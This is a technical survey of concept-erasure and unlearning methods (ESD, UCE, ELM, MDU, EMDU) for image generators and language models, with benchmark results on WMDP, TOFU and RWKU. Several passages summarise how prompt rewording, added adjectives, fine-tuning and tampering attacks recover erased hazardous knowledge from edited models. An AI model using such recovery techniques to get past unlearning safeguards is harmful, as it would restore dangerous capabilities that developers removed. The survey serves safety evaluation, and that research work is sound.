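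All seven methods appear successful with ordinary prompts, but the other tests show large differences between them. UCE and ESD-x, the two methods that edit only cross-attention weights using the concept's name, leave the most of the concept intact. For these two, a low score on an ordinary prompt is weak evidence of what the model can still draw.

An image begun by the original model may already contain the outline of the concept, so completing it does not prove that the edited model retained knowledge of the concept. Comparing erasure methods is more informative, because all the edited models received the same kind of unfinished image, and those edited with gradient ascent rarely completed it as the concept. But gradient ascent also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, so it may seem thorough partly because it made the model worse at generating images in general.

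Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the erased concept. Models erased with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to draw one consistent substitute. The ESD models drew more varied images, similar to those a model draws without a prompt. This fits ESD's training target, which starts from the no-prompt reference, and suggests that the model has stopped responding to the concept's name.

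The choice of layers does not fully determine the kind of erasure. Lu and colleagues place ESD-u with the avoidance methods even though it trains layers outside cross-attention. It resisted most probes better than ESD-x did, but it still trains on a single name, which may limit how much of the underlying knowledge it changes. Lu and colleagues call their division "not absolute". The task-vector model resisted inputs found by search but could still recognisably fill in missing parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

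Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unlearning or Concealment?* that existing erasure methods mostly separate a concept from its prompts and leave it in the model, though they found that one method, SDD, appeared to have removed nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) likewise describes many existing methods as redirecting what the model draws when the text refers to the concept.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether internal signals from the original model could make an edited model draw an erased concept again, without changing its weights or prompts. The study covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts. Recovery was most common for objects and nudity after edits to cross-attention, while most artistic styles and copyrighted characters showed little. ESD-x models recovered cats and some other objects much more often than ESD-u models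 did, but both recovered bicycles fully.

Shi and colleagues caution that the signals carry information about the concept. An edited model might construct the concept from that information, and some of the recovered images contained only its textures or parts. The audit is therefore weaker evidence that the model still stores the concept than the recovery rates might suggest, but it does show that the rest of the network can often still turn such a signal into a picture.

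### Erasing nudity outside cross-attention

ESD-u, which tunes the layers outside cross-attention, removes nudity better than ESD-x, which tunes cross-attention, so the text pathway is not the best place to remove every concept. The original ESD experiments suggested this, and Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) confirmed it with a different measure in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*. They generated images from the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted those in which a detector found exposed body parts. The share was 16.69% for the original model, 10.25% after ESD-x and 5.32% after ESD-u. The order stayed the same when they required the detector to be more confident.

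Bui and colleagues give the same reason seen in the ESD experiments, which is that many prompts lead to nudity without using an explicit word. But users can request an object or an artist's style in only a few ways, so weakening the model's response to its name works well.

UCE's result in the same experiments complicates this explanation. UCE edits only cross-attention, yet it reduced the share of images with exposed body parts to 6.87%, much closer to ESD-u's result than to ESD-x's. The outcome therefore depends on how a method edits the text pathway as well as on whether it edits anything else. Cross-attention edits can suppress many of these images even though the prompts often do not name the concept.

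### Related words and combinations

Ordinary language can also defeat an erasure that depends on a name. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 5,056 prompts about 79 everyday objects and used it to test six erasure methods, including UCE and ESD. Each object appears alone and in combinations with a size, a colour and a material, such as "small red wooden car". The objects belong to 11 broader categories, such as vehicles, food and furniture.

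In one test, researchers erased a broad category and then prompted the model for its members. After they erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and other vehicles still produced recognisable vehicles in 92–95% of images, depending on the method. The unedited model did so in 96%, so the erasure had almost no effect. In seven of the 11 categories, the share stayed above 80% for every method. Erasure worked best on indoor and kitchen objects, where the share was still 57–66%.

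Adding an adjective could bring an erased concept back. All the methods stopped the model from drawing a bird when prompted with "a bird", but "a red bird" still produced one. On average across the erased concepts and their variants, a classifier recognised the target in 23–34% of images after erasure, compared with 93% before. Erasure was generally weaker for prompts that were less similar to the erased name.

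The methods also removed things they should have kept. Accuracy on concepts outside the target fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, with the largest drops on closely related concepts. For example, after "blue couch" was erased, one model could no longer draw a blue chair. The same erasure can therefore be too narrow for some prompts and too broad for others.

In prompts with two objects, erasing one could also have the side effect of moving its adjective to the other. When a prompt asked for a wooden bench and a bird, erasing "bench" could produce a wooden bird. The word "wooden" was still in the prompt, and the model's attention for that word had moved from the bench to the bird. Across the six methods, the erased object's adjective appeared on the other object in 52–61% of images, compared with 35% in the unedited model.

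One remedy is to erase more than a single name. Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one after another worked better than erasing only the object or all 63 variants at once. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that a single word can stand for a concept and call their alternative "diversified unlearning". *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) starts from a set of related prompts and generates images with and without the concept. It then groups the differences between these images into several "prototypes", each representing one way the concept can appear.

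These remedies still work through the text pathway, and so do the requests that get past the erasure of a single name. "Car" and "red bird" reach the generator through the same encoder and cross-attention layers as "vehicle" and "bird". The benchmark is therefore strong evidence that one name does not cover all requests for a concept, but it does not show that typed requests can bypass the text pathway.

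### How far the premise holds for images

*TEA* gives the bottleneck an exact form. It describes a text-to-image model as

M = G ∘ τ

where τ is the text encoder and G is the generator that turns the encoder's output into an image. If G stays fixed and its random noise does not depend on the prompt, the prompt can affect the image only through the output of τ. This follows from the architecture, so it remains true even though G stores knowledge in many layers.

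The guarantee covers a user who can only type a prompt, not someone who supplies an unfinished image or changes the activations inside G. The probes by Lu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues can therefore succeed without contradicting it. The guarantee also doesn't protect a model whose weights are public because, as Bui and colleagues point out, anyone with the original text encoder can put it back and undo an edit made to the encoder.

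Even for typed prompts, the guarantee does not identify which encoder outputs lead to the concept. *TEA* derives an upper limit on how often an edited model will show the concept. The limit has two parts: how often the concept appears when prompts do not ask for it, and how far the encoder's outputs for prompts that ask for it differ from its outputs for prompts that do not. Training can make the second part small only if it covers all the prompts that call up the concept, including those that never name it.

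A few prompts may represent most requests for a single artist's style, so an edit to the text pathway can work well in ordinary use. An edit to remove nudity or a broad category such as vehicles must cover a much wider range of prompts. In both cases the generator may still be able to draw the concept, but the developer knows that every typed request must enter through the text pathway.

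## Erasure of Language Memory: the same objective in a language model

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) applies the idea behind Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) to language models, which have no separate input for the prompt. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues introduced ELM in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) and revised the paper twice in 2025. Gandikota also led the work on ESD, and the ELM paper names ESD as its inspiration for making a concept less likely to appear, so the two methods are easy to compare.

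### Guidance for text

ESD took its target from classifier-free guidance, which compares a model's predictions with and without a prompt. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, showed that the same comparison works in a language model. At each step the program computes a new score for every possible next token w:

score(w) = log P(w | text) + γ · [log P(w | c, text) − log P(w | text)]

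Here c is the prompt, "text" is what the model has written so far, and γ (gamma) sets the strength. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and a higher value exaggerates the prompt's effect. With γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B correctly predicted the last word of 81.3% of passages in the LAMBADA benchmark, up from 73.6%. Replacing the unprompted prediction with one made from a "negative prompt" steers the text away from what that prompt describes. All this happens during generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

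Sanchez and colleagues point out that a language model, unlike an image generator, needs no special training to predict without a prompt, because it has already learned to continue text that starts anywhere. The program can get this prediction by deleting the prompt.

However, an unfinished image can still carry traces of a concept after the prompt is deleted, but unfinished text can name the concept explicitly. For example, if a language model has already written "Harry boarded the train to", its next prediction will draw on the Harry Potter books with or without the user's prompt.

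### A prefix as a class label

To make a concept less likely, ELM needs to measure how strongly a text belongs to it. It can get this measure from the language model itself by using Bayes' rule as ESD does, so it needs no separate classifier. For example, adding the prefix "Here is a text about biology." makes a chapter from a biology textbook more probable than it would be without the prefix, and a news article about finance less probable. The change in probability therefore measures how well the prefix fits the text as a label.

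ELM uses two labels. An "expert" prefix, c₋, introduces the text as the work of a specialist in the subject that the model should lose, and a "novice" prefix, c₊, introduces it as the work of someone who knows nothing about it. The target for each next token w is

target(w | text) ∝ P(w | text) · [P(w | c₊, text) / P(w | c₋, text)]^η

All three probabilities come from the original model. The ratio lowers the probability of words that an expert would be more likely to use than a novice, and η again sets the strength.

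In an invented example, the original model has to continue a sentence about where Harry went to school. It gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 0.80 and all other words, treated as one option, 0.20. After the novice prefix the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.70, and after the expert prefix 0.90 and 0.10. With η = 1, the formula gives:

- "Hogwarts": 0.80 × 0.30 / 0.90 ≈ 0.27
- other words: 0.20 × 0.70 / 0.10 = 1.40

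Dividing both by their sum, 1.67, gives a target of 0.16 for "Hogwarts" and 0.84 for the other words.

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues set η to 500, which makes the target far more extreme. Read literally, the formula then gives a word that is only 1% more probable under the novice prefix about 145 times its original weight. The target will favour the words that best separate a novice from an expert, even if they fit the sentence poorly. This may be one reason smaller models needed an extra training term to keep their text readable.

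During training, the original model reads each passage three times: with the novice prefix, with the expert prefix and with neither. The program combines the three sets of predictions into a target at every token. The edited model reads the same passage without a prefix, and training minimises the cross-entropy between its prediction and the target:

erase loss = −Σ target(w) · log P_edited(w)

In the Hogwarts example, the loss starts at 1.39 and reaches its minimum of 0.44 when the edited model matches the target. The model should then make the novice-like prediction when given a passage about the concept, without needing the prefixes.

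### ESD and ELM side by side

In logarithms, and leaving out the constants that make probabilities add up to one, the two targets are:

ESD: log P(x) − η · [log P(x | c) − log P(x)]

ELM: log P(w | text) − η · [log P(w | c₋, text) − log P(w | c₊, text)]

ELM and ESD both subtract the difference between a prediction that favours the concept and one that should not. If the novice prefix were empty, ELM's formula would have the same form as ESD's. The two methods differ mostly in how the developer applies the formula.

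| Part of the method | ESD | ELM |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | The concept's name, from which the model draws its own images | Thousands of existing passages about the subject |
| Input to the edited model | The name and a partly denoised image | A passage without a prefix |
| Prediction to move away from | With the concept's name | With the expert prefix |
| Reference | Without a prompt | With the novice prefix |
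| Weights that change | Cross-attention (ESD-x) or the rest of the U-Net (ESD-u) | Low-rank adapters in early layers |
| Other training terms | None | Retention and, for smaller models, fluency |

ESD, as Gandikota and colleagues presented it, needs only the name of a style. ELM used 5,000 passages to erase biosecurity knowledge, 1,000 for cybersecurity and 3,000 for Harry Potter, each up to 700 characters long. The architecture makes this change nearly unavoidable, because a language model has no fixed prompt embedding on which training with a single phrase could act. "Hogwarts", a description of a lightning-shaped scar or a line of dialogue can each lead to Harry Potter, and the erasure has to work for all of them. A developer could have the model generate the passages instead of taking them from an existing collection, much as ESD trains on images produced by the generator itself.

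This makes ELM's erasure less dependent on the prompt than ESD's. The concept's name appears in the prefixes and helps define the target, but the content of the passages triggers the erasure. How far the erasure spreads should therefore depend on the ways the passages in the collection discuss the subject.

The architecture also makes the no-prompt reference less effective. When the expert prefix is removed, the model still sees the passage, which is itself about the concept. In the Hogwarts example, using the prediction without a prefix as the reference would give "Hogwarts" a weight of 0.80 × 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.71 and other words 0.20 × 0.20 / 0.10 = 0.40. The target for "Hogwarts" would be 0.64, compared with 0.16 when the novice prefix provides the reference. A developer could still use this version, because a higher strength could lower the target.

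The novice persona is a design choice, and on their project page Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues mention "expert in biology" as an alternative for the bioweapons case. Neither persona is guaranteed to be free of the concept. Even when prompted as a novice, the model has to continue a passage that an expert wrote, and it may do so correctly.

Without cross-attention layers to edit, any weights that ELM changes will also process unrelated questions and the model's own answers. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues could still choose whether to use low-rank adapters and where to put them. After a search over settings, they placed rank-4 adapters in layers 4 to 7 of the model Zephyr-7B, partly because earlier research had located factual knowledge in early and middle layers. Fully fine-tuning those layers erased slightly more biosecurity knowledge but badly damaged general knowledge. The edited model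 scored 45.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, compared with 56.6% when training changed only the adapters.

ELM adds a retention term, which is a loss on a retain set, because the model uses the edited weights for every kind of text. ESD has no such term, although UCE's list of concepts to preserve has a similar purpose. ESD-u also changes shared layers and damages other object classes, which suggests that image generators could benefit from a retention term too.

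The fluency term addresses a problem that comes from generating text one token at a time. The erase loss trains the model on passages that people wrote, but when the edited model answers a question, it has to continue its own words, and one odd word can disrupt the next. To train the model for this, the program first adds a standard reply after the prompt. The reply calls the concept harmful and proposes to "change the topic to something more fun and interesting". The program then generates new text with the modified probabilities and trains the edited model on that text.

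That reply fits poorly with the stated aim of a model that behaves as if it had never encountered the concept, because such a model would have no basis for calling it harmful. The fluency term trains the model to do something closer to changing the subject, and it was unnecessary for the two largest models in the study.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

The main tests used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues applied ELM to open models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives scores before and after erasure with all three training terms.

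| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4% → 29.7% | 44.3% → 27.2% | 58.5% → 56.6% | 6.0 → 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2% → 33.3% | 45.3% → 26.6% | 62.1% → 57.2% | 9.1 → 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% → 33.1% | 61.8% → 27.1% | 80.8% → 78.4% | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.4% → 33.7% | 54.8% → 28.2% | 77.7% → 75.2% | 2.8 → 4.8 |

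Cybersecurity scores fell nearly to chance. On biosecurity, the edited models kept 12% to 18% of their original margin above chance. General-knowledge scores fell by about two percentage points in three of the four models and by five in Llama-3-8B. In a separate test on Harry Potter questions with Llama-2-7B Chat, ELM worked less well, leaving about a third of the original margin above chance.

Reverse perplexity measures fluency. The edited model answers questions about the erased subject, and a different language model is used to score how predictable the answers are. Lower scores mean more predictable text. On Zephyr, ELM scored 10.9, much better than the 24.8 for RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU pushes the model's internal activations for forget-set text towards a random direction. RMU erased about as much knowledge as ELM and preserved slightly more general knowledge,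 so ELM's main advantage on that model was fluency.

Predictable text can still make little sense. When the edited Zephyr was given a question from the biosecurity set, its response drifted to television and a video game. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues acknowledge that the output sometimes lacks coherence in meaning. Llama-3-8B's output became more predictable after the edit, which is unlikely to mean that its quality improved.

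They also removed or replaced parts of the training on Zephyr:

| Version | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 11.0 |
| No erase term | 64.8% | 42.7% | 58.0% | 2.7 |
| No retention term | 24.3% | 25.8% | 23.6% | 22.0 |
| No fluency term | 27.6% | 26.4% | 55.7% | 29.8 |
| Random target in the erase term | 57.9% | 28.7% | 57.8% | 10.9 |

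Without the retention term, training erased everything, including general knowledge. Without the fluency term, it erased slightly more than the full objective did, but the model produced gibberish on the erased subjects.

The last row tests the central idea by replacing the novice–expert target with random numbers and keeping the other terms. Biosecurity knowledge mostly survived, so the comparison between novice and expert matters there. On cybersecurity, however, the random target worked almost as well as the real one, so the low cybersecurity scores are weak evidence that the model's own distinction between novice and expert guides the erasure.

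Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues checked whether the model kept knowledge that its answers might not show. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the correct option from a layer's activations. After ELM, the probes performed near chance in every layer of Zephyr. When the model read text about the erased subjects, the size of its activations was unusual in early layers but returned to normal by the middle layers. The researchers take this as a sign that ELM changes how the model first processes such text and leaves its later text prediction intact.

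### Which access routes the tests covered

The knowledge scores in the original study come only from multiple-choice questions, and Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues state that they tested only English. They used free-form answers to measure fluency but did not score them for correctness. They also ran automated searches for text that would make the model produce the erased material. These searches still failed on the edited models after more than 5,000 rounds, but succeeded on the original models within 200.

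Later evaluations by other groups cover more routes, and their results are less favourable. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked the WMDP questions without answer options and had another model judge whether each reply implied the correct answer. The original model's replies did so 70% of the time, compared with 38% after ELM, the highest of the 12 methods, and 16% after RMU. After ELM, a user could therefore still get many of the answers just by asking. Some methods scored near zero because they had damaged the model's ability to write, so a low score doesn't prove selective forgetting.

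Fan and colleagues call ELM a "rejection-based" method because it steers the model towards refusal-like answers. ELM's fluency term includes a standard reply, which gives that label some support.

ELM did better when tested with open-ended questions on less technical subjects. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues erased 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, trying 100 settings of each method for every concept and model. After ELM, Gemma-2-2B kept 15% of its original accuracy on the erased concepts and Llama-3.1-8B kept 21%. But accuracy on neighbouring topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter, fell to 54% and 71% of its original level. PISCES, a competing method introduced in the same study, reduced accuracy on the erased concepts further and preserved more of it on neighbouring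 topics.

ELM may reduce general ability more in small models. *CRISP* (2025), which also proposes a competing method, reports that ELM reduced Gemma-2-2B's biosecurity score to 27.8%, but its MMLU score fell from 46.3% to 35.8% and its fluency rating from 1.07 to 0.14.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewording biosecurity questions or altering the text around them could recover the answers. On the standard questions, the version of Zephyr edited with ELM scored about 30%. One simple change to the surrounding text raised that to 57.3%, close to the unedited model's 66.5%. None of the seven other methods in the study showed a comparable recovery.

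With the altered prompts, probes could again read the answers from ELM's internal layers. The original probe results therefore held for ordinary questions but did not show that the knowledge had left the weights. The adapters in the early layers may suppress the subject when they detect it, while unusual inputs get past them to later layers that can still produce the answer. Jang and colleagues leave the cause to future work. If this explanation is right, ELM creates something like a bottleneck of its own, with the same weakness as cross-attention edits in image generators.

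Evidence from automated prompt attacks is mixed. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of five such attacks raised ELM's biosecurity score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24% to 38%, whereas Fan and colleagues found that ELM had almost no resistance to theirs. The comparison by Che and colleagues is not fully independent, because Gandikota is a co-author. In it, RMU lowered the biosecurity score to 26% on the same model, with the same MMLU score as ELM (59%). In the original ELM study, RMU lowered the biosecurity score only to 46.2%, so that study's settings probably understated RMU's effectiveness.

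Further training gives the clearest sign that knowledge survived. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues retrained their edited Zephyr on the forget set, which raised its biosecurity score from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering about a third of what it had lost. In tests by Che and colleagues, changes to the weights raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 24% to 71%, slightly above its original 70%.

Such training might teach the models the answers again. To reduce that risk, Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed passages containing answers to the test questions from the text about each concept before retraining their models on it. Accuracy after ELM still returned to 85% of its original level in Gemma and 103% in Llama. The models could hardly have learned the answers from the remaining text, so most of the knowledge must already have been in them.

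Two ways of recovering erased knowledge remain largely untested for ELM. Jang and colleagues included translated questions among their rewordings, but no published evaluation appears to have tested ELM systematically across languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 174 combinations of language and script but applies it to three other methods. There also appears to be no test of ELM on multi-hop questions, where a model could work out an erased fact by combining facts it still has.

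## Text diffusion models and autoregressive image models as a test

Stable Diffusion and GPT-type language models differ in their medium, their generation process and whether they have a separate text pathway. Comparing ESD with ELM changes all of these at once, so it doesn't show which one makes erasure harder in language models. Some newer models combine the features differently:

| Model | Output | Generation | How the prompt enters |
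|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Image | Diffusion | Text encoder and cross-attention |
| FLUX | Image | Diffusion | Text encoder, then attention shared with the image |
| Infinity | Image | Autoregressive, from coarse to fine | Text encoder and cross-attention |
| Janus-Pro, Liquid | Image | Autoregressive, token by token | In the same sequence as the image |
| LLaDA, Dream | Text | Diffusion | In the same sequence as the answer |
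| GPT-2, Llama | Text | Autoregressive, token by token | In the same sequence as the answer |

FLUX is a borderline case, because text and image share its attention layers but have separate queries, keys and values. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that swapping the value vectors between a cat prompt and a dog prompt changed the animal in the picture, whereas swapping the keys had little effect.

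### How masked diffusion language models work

LLaDA and Dream, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, are masked diffusion language models. Instead of removing noise, they learn to fill in hidden words. During training, the program picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones:

loss = −(1/t) · Σ over hidden positions log P(token | visible text)

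Dividing by t compensates for the varying number of hidden tokens. To teach the model to answer questions, developers continue training with the same loss but hide parts of the answer while the whole question stays visible.

When a user asks "Where was Mary Shelley born?", the program puts a row of masks after the question. The model predicts all the masked positions at once. The program keeps some of these predictions, and the model predicts the rest again with the kept words as part of its input. This repeats until no masks remain. Attention works in both directions, so a word near the end of the answer can influence one near the beginning, which is impossible in a GPT-type model.

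Like Stable Diffusion, text diffusion models such as LLaDA refine a whole output gradually, and they can predict without a prompt if the program replaces the question with masks. But the question and the answer form one sequence and pass through the same weights. If erasure were easier in image generators because of their generation process, ESD's approach should carry over to LLaDA fairly well.

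### Pulling the answer back towards the no-prompt reference

Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tried a version of that approach in May 2026. They describe learning a fact as moving the model's prompted prediction away from its prediction without the prompt, and their method, Masked Diffusion Unlearning (MDU), moves it back. For each question x in the forget set, the program hides part of the correct answer, which leaves a partly masked answer y. The loss is the average over the hidden positions of

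KL( P_edited(· | x, y) ‖ R ), with R(w) ∝ P_original(w | m, y)^τ

Here m is a row of masks in place of the question, and R is the target. The exponent τ (tau), which Lee and colleagues call the temperature, lies between 0 and 1. At τ = 1 the target is the no-prompt reference itself. At τ = 0 every token in the vocabulary has the same probability. Values in between flatten the reference, so that probabilities of 80% and 20% become about 67% and 33% at τ = 0.5. (In most other work a higher temperature flattens a distribution, but here a lower one does.)

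Lee and colleagues cite ESD as a precedent for MDU. At τ = 1, MDU's target matches ESD's with the strength η set to zero, because MDU returns to the reference and goes no further. MDU also trains on a list of questions and answers, whereas ESD trains on a single name.

To check that the reference lacked the fact, they examined a question about an invented author born in Taipei, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. With the question masked and only "The author's full name is" visible, the model continued with "Rizvi Alvi" and a birthplace in Karachi. As intended, the continuation kept the form of the answer without its content. However, none of the visible words in this example came from the author's name.

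The main test used TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious facts. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the facts, then tried to remove a tenth of them. The table shows how much of the correct answer's wording appeared in each model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | LLaDA, forget | LLaDA, retain | Dream, forget | Dream, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.954 | 0.966 |
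| MDU, τ = 0 | 0.069 | 0.868 | 0.191 | 0.904 |
| MDU, τ = 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.853 | 0.158 | 0.931 |
| MDU, τ = 1 | 0.034 | 0.511 | 0.199 | 0.903 |

On LLaDA, the pure no-prompt reference produced the lowest overlap on the forget set but also erased much of what the model should have kept. Lower temperatures gave a far better balance. They also beat six methods adapted from ordinary language models, the most effective of which reduced overlap to 0.122 on the forget set and 0.696 on the retain set. Lee and colleagues say that higher temperatures generally preserve more retained knowledge, but their LLaDA results on TOFU don't show this. The pattern is clearer on RWKU, a benchmark about real people such as Bruce Lee, where LLaDA's score on related knowledge rose from 0.330 at τ = 0 to 0.431 at τ = 1.

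The lower temperatures have a drawback that the table doesn't show. At τ = 0 the target contains no language, and LLaDA answered a question about an author's name with "Author Author quis quis quis". At τ = 1 its answers were fluent but wrong, though some were only partly wrong. It gave October 26, 1951 as the birth date of an author born on June 9, 1951, and answered "John Patrick Ryan" when asked to name Edward Patrick Sullivan from his birth details. These two partial matches could be coincidence, but they are what one would expect if the reference still contained part of the fact.

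### When the answer gives the fact away

*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, October 2026) gave a reason why it might. MDU uses the original model as a reference and hides the whole question from it, but only a random part of the answer. For the author from Taipei, the original model may therefore receive a row of masks followed by "name", another mask and "Hsiao Yun-Hwa". When more of the answer is hidden, its input may still include "Yun-Hwa" while it predicts the word before that. The original model has learned this name, so its "no-prompt" prediction for the missing part can be correct. The loss then trains the edited model to keep the fact.

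This should happen often. For a four-token name, the program hides all four tokens in a fifth of cases (the integral of t⁴ from 0 to 1) and leaves all four visible in another fifth, because t is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. In the remaining three fifths, the reference model predicts part of the name with the rest visible.

Garber and Tirer trained LLaDA with MDU at τ = 1 and asked it two questions about the same author. When they asked for the full name of the author born in Seoul on a certain date, the model gave the wrong name, Ji-Ho Lee. When they asked where Ji-Yeon Park was born, it correctly answered "the vibrant city of Seoul, South Korea". Both questions were in the forget set, so the training covered both directions but blocked only one. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that knew nothing about Ji-Yeon Park might still guess Seoul from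 a Korean name.

ELM has a similar problem because its training passages still show the subject after the expert prefix is removed. ESD's partly denoised images can also show the concept, but it is usually harder to predict the rest of a picture from a few brushstrokes than the rest of a name from half of it.

Garber and Tirer's remedy, full answer-span masking, hides both the question and the entire answer from the reference model. The edited model still receives the question and a partly hidden answer.

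### A separate fault in the training

Garber and Tirer also found a problem that would remain even if the reference were perfectly clean. The KL divergence is not symmetric, and MDU measures it from the edited model to the reference. Let q be the edited model's probabilities and r the reference's. Training changes the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, and the gradient for the score of token j is

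- for KL(q ‖ r), as in MDU: q_j · [log(q_j / r_j) − KL(q ‖ r)]
- for KL(r ‖ q), the reverse: q_j − r_j

With a vocabulary of two tokens, suppose the edited model gives the memorised token a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.001, while the target gives each 0.5. In MDU's direction, log(0.999/0.5) is about 0.692 and the divergence about 0.685, so the gradient is 0.999 × (0.692 − 0.685), or about 0.007. In the reverse direction, the gradient is 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499, about 70 times as large. Both divergences are smallest when q equals r, but MDU's direction produces a very small gradient when the model is almost certain of the answer.

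The reverse direction's advantage depends on the model being nearly certain of the memorised token. For a simplified case with LLaDA's vocabulary of 126,464 tokens and a uniform target, Garber and Tirer calculate that MDU's direction gives the larger gradient until that token's probability reaches about 0.93. At 0.999, the reverse direction's gradient is 54 times as large as MDU's.

Many answers on TOFU are in that range. Before unlearning, LLaDA gave the correct token a probability above 0.99 at 77% of 7,211 tested positions. Nine rounds of training in MDU's direction reduced this share to 19%, and the reverse direction reduced it to 1%. Both runs used the same partly visible answers, so the difference comes from the direction of the divergence, not from the reference's input.

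The two faults need separate remedies. Reversing the divergence helps the model reach its target, but that isn't enough if the target contains the fact. Hiding the answer removes the fact from the target, but training may still stall before reaching it. Garber and Tirer tested each change alone and then the combination, which they call Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning (EMDU). They measured word overlap and the average probability that the model gave to the words of the correct forget-set answers.

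| Version | LLaDA: forget overlap | LLaDA: answer probability | LLaDA: retain overlap | Dream: forget overlap | Dream: answer probability | Dream: retain overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.822 | 0.337 | 0.808 | 0.931 | 0.837 | 0.944 |
| MDU | 0.113 | 0.153 | 0.467 | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.394 |
| Reversed divergence only | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.644 | 0.000 | 0.107 | 0.512 |
| Hidden answer only | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.409 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.636 |
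| Both (EMDU) | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.802 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.855 |

Either change nearly eliminated the overlap, but they lowered the probability of the correct answer by different amounts. On LLaDA, reversing the divergence roughly halved that probability, and hiding the answer cut it to about a tenth. Hiding the answer also helped after the divergence had been reversed, which is the best evidence that visible answer words contaminate the reference. Only the combination kept the retain score close to its original level. On Dream, even EMDU lowered the score on general world facts, from 0.853 to 0.725.

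EMDU's low overlap scores need careful interpretation because the models mostly stop answering forget-set questions. They returned empty answers to 72% of these questions on LLaDA and 99% on Dream, compared with at most 0.5% of other questions. Simply training the models to give empty answers on the forget set worked less well, leaving the correct answers with a probability of 0.245 on LLaDA and 0.553 on Dream. EMDU must therefore do more than suppress the reply. Its overlap scores also stayed low on TOFU's paraphrased questions (0.090 on LLaDA and 0.008 on Dream).

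The improvement was smaller on real people in RWKU. EMDU reduced LLaDA's score on direct questions from 0.484 to 0.120, while MDU reduced it to 0.320. On Dream, the score on the harder questions about related people fell from 0.361 to 0.152, so the erasure spread well beyond its targets.

The baseline is in some doubt because Garber and Tirer could not reproduce the original MDU results. The largest gap was on Dream, where they measured a retain overlap of 0.394 at τ = 1, while Lee and colleagues had reported 0.903. The released code came without trained models, and Lee and colleagues had not given learning rates for the unlearning stage. By default, the code used one of TOFU's evaluation files as the retain set, which could have inflated the retain scores. Comparisons within Garber and Tirer's table are therefore more reliable than comparisons between the two papers.

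### Erasure in image models that work like language models

Janus-Pro reverses the combination by producing images with a language model. An encoder converts pictures into a sequence of discrete tokens, each representing a small patch. The language model reads the prompt and predicts the image tokens one after another, and a decoder turns them into a picture. If the output medium made no difference, erasure should be about as hard in Janus-Pro as in a GPT-type model.

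Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EAR*, first tried transferring ESD directly by applying its loss to randomly chosen patches. The images broke down, and training on "nudity" didn't affect prompts containing "naked". But in Stable Diffusion, Li and colleagues had found that ESD training on "nudity" considerably shifted the prediction for "naked". Fan and colleagues argue that a language model separates near-synonyms more finely than CLIP does, so one word no longer stands for the concept.

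Their own method, EAR (Erasure Autoregressive Model), keeps ESD's formula but changes almost everything around it:

- **Layers.** Janus-Pro has no cross-attention to edit, so EAR trains the first five layers of the shared language model. Training four was too weak, and training eight or ten damaged other concepts.
- **Prompts.** Six language models write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the concept. An image classifier discards the pairs that don't work.
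- **Reference.** The prompt without the concept takes the place of the empty prompt.
- **Loss.** The program adds up the loss over a run of neighbouring patches before using it, and ignores runs where the loss is small, because most patches have nothing to do with the concept.

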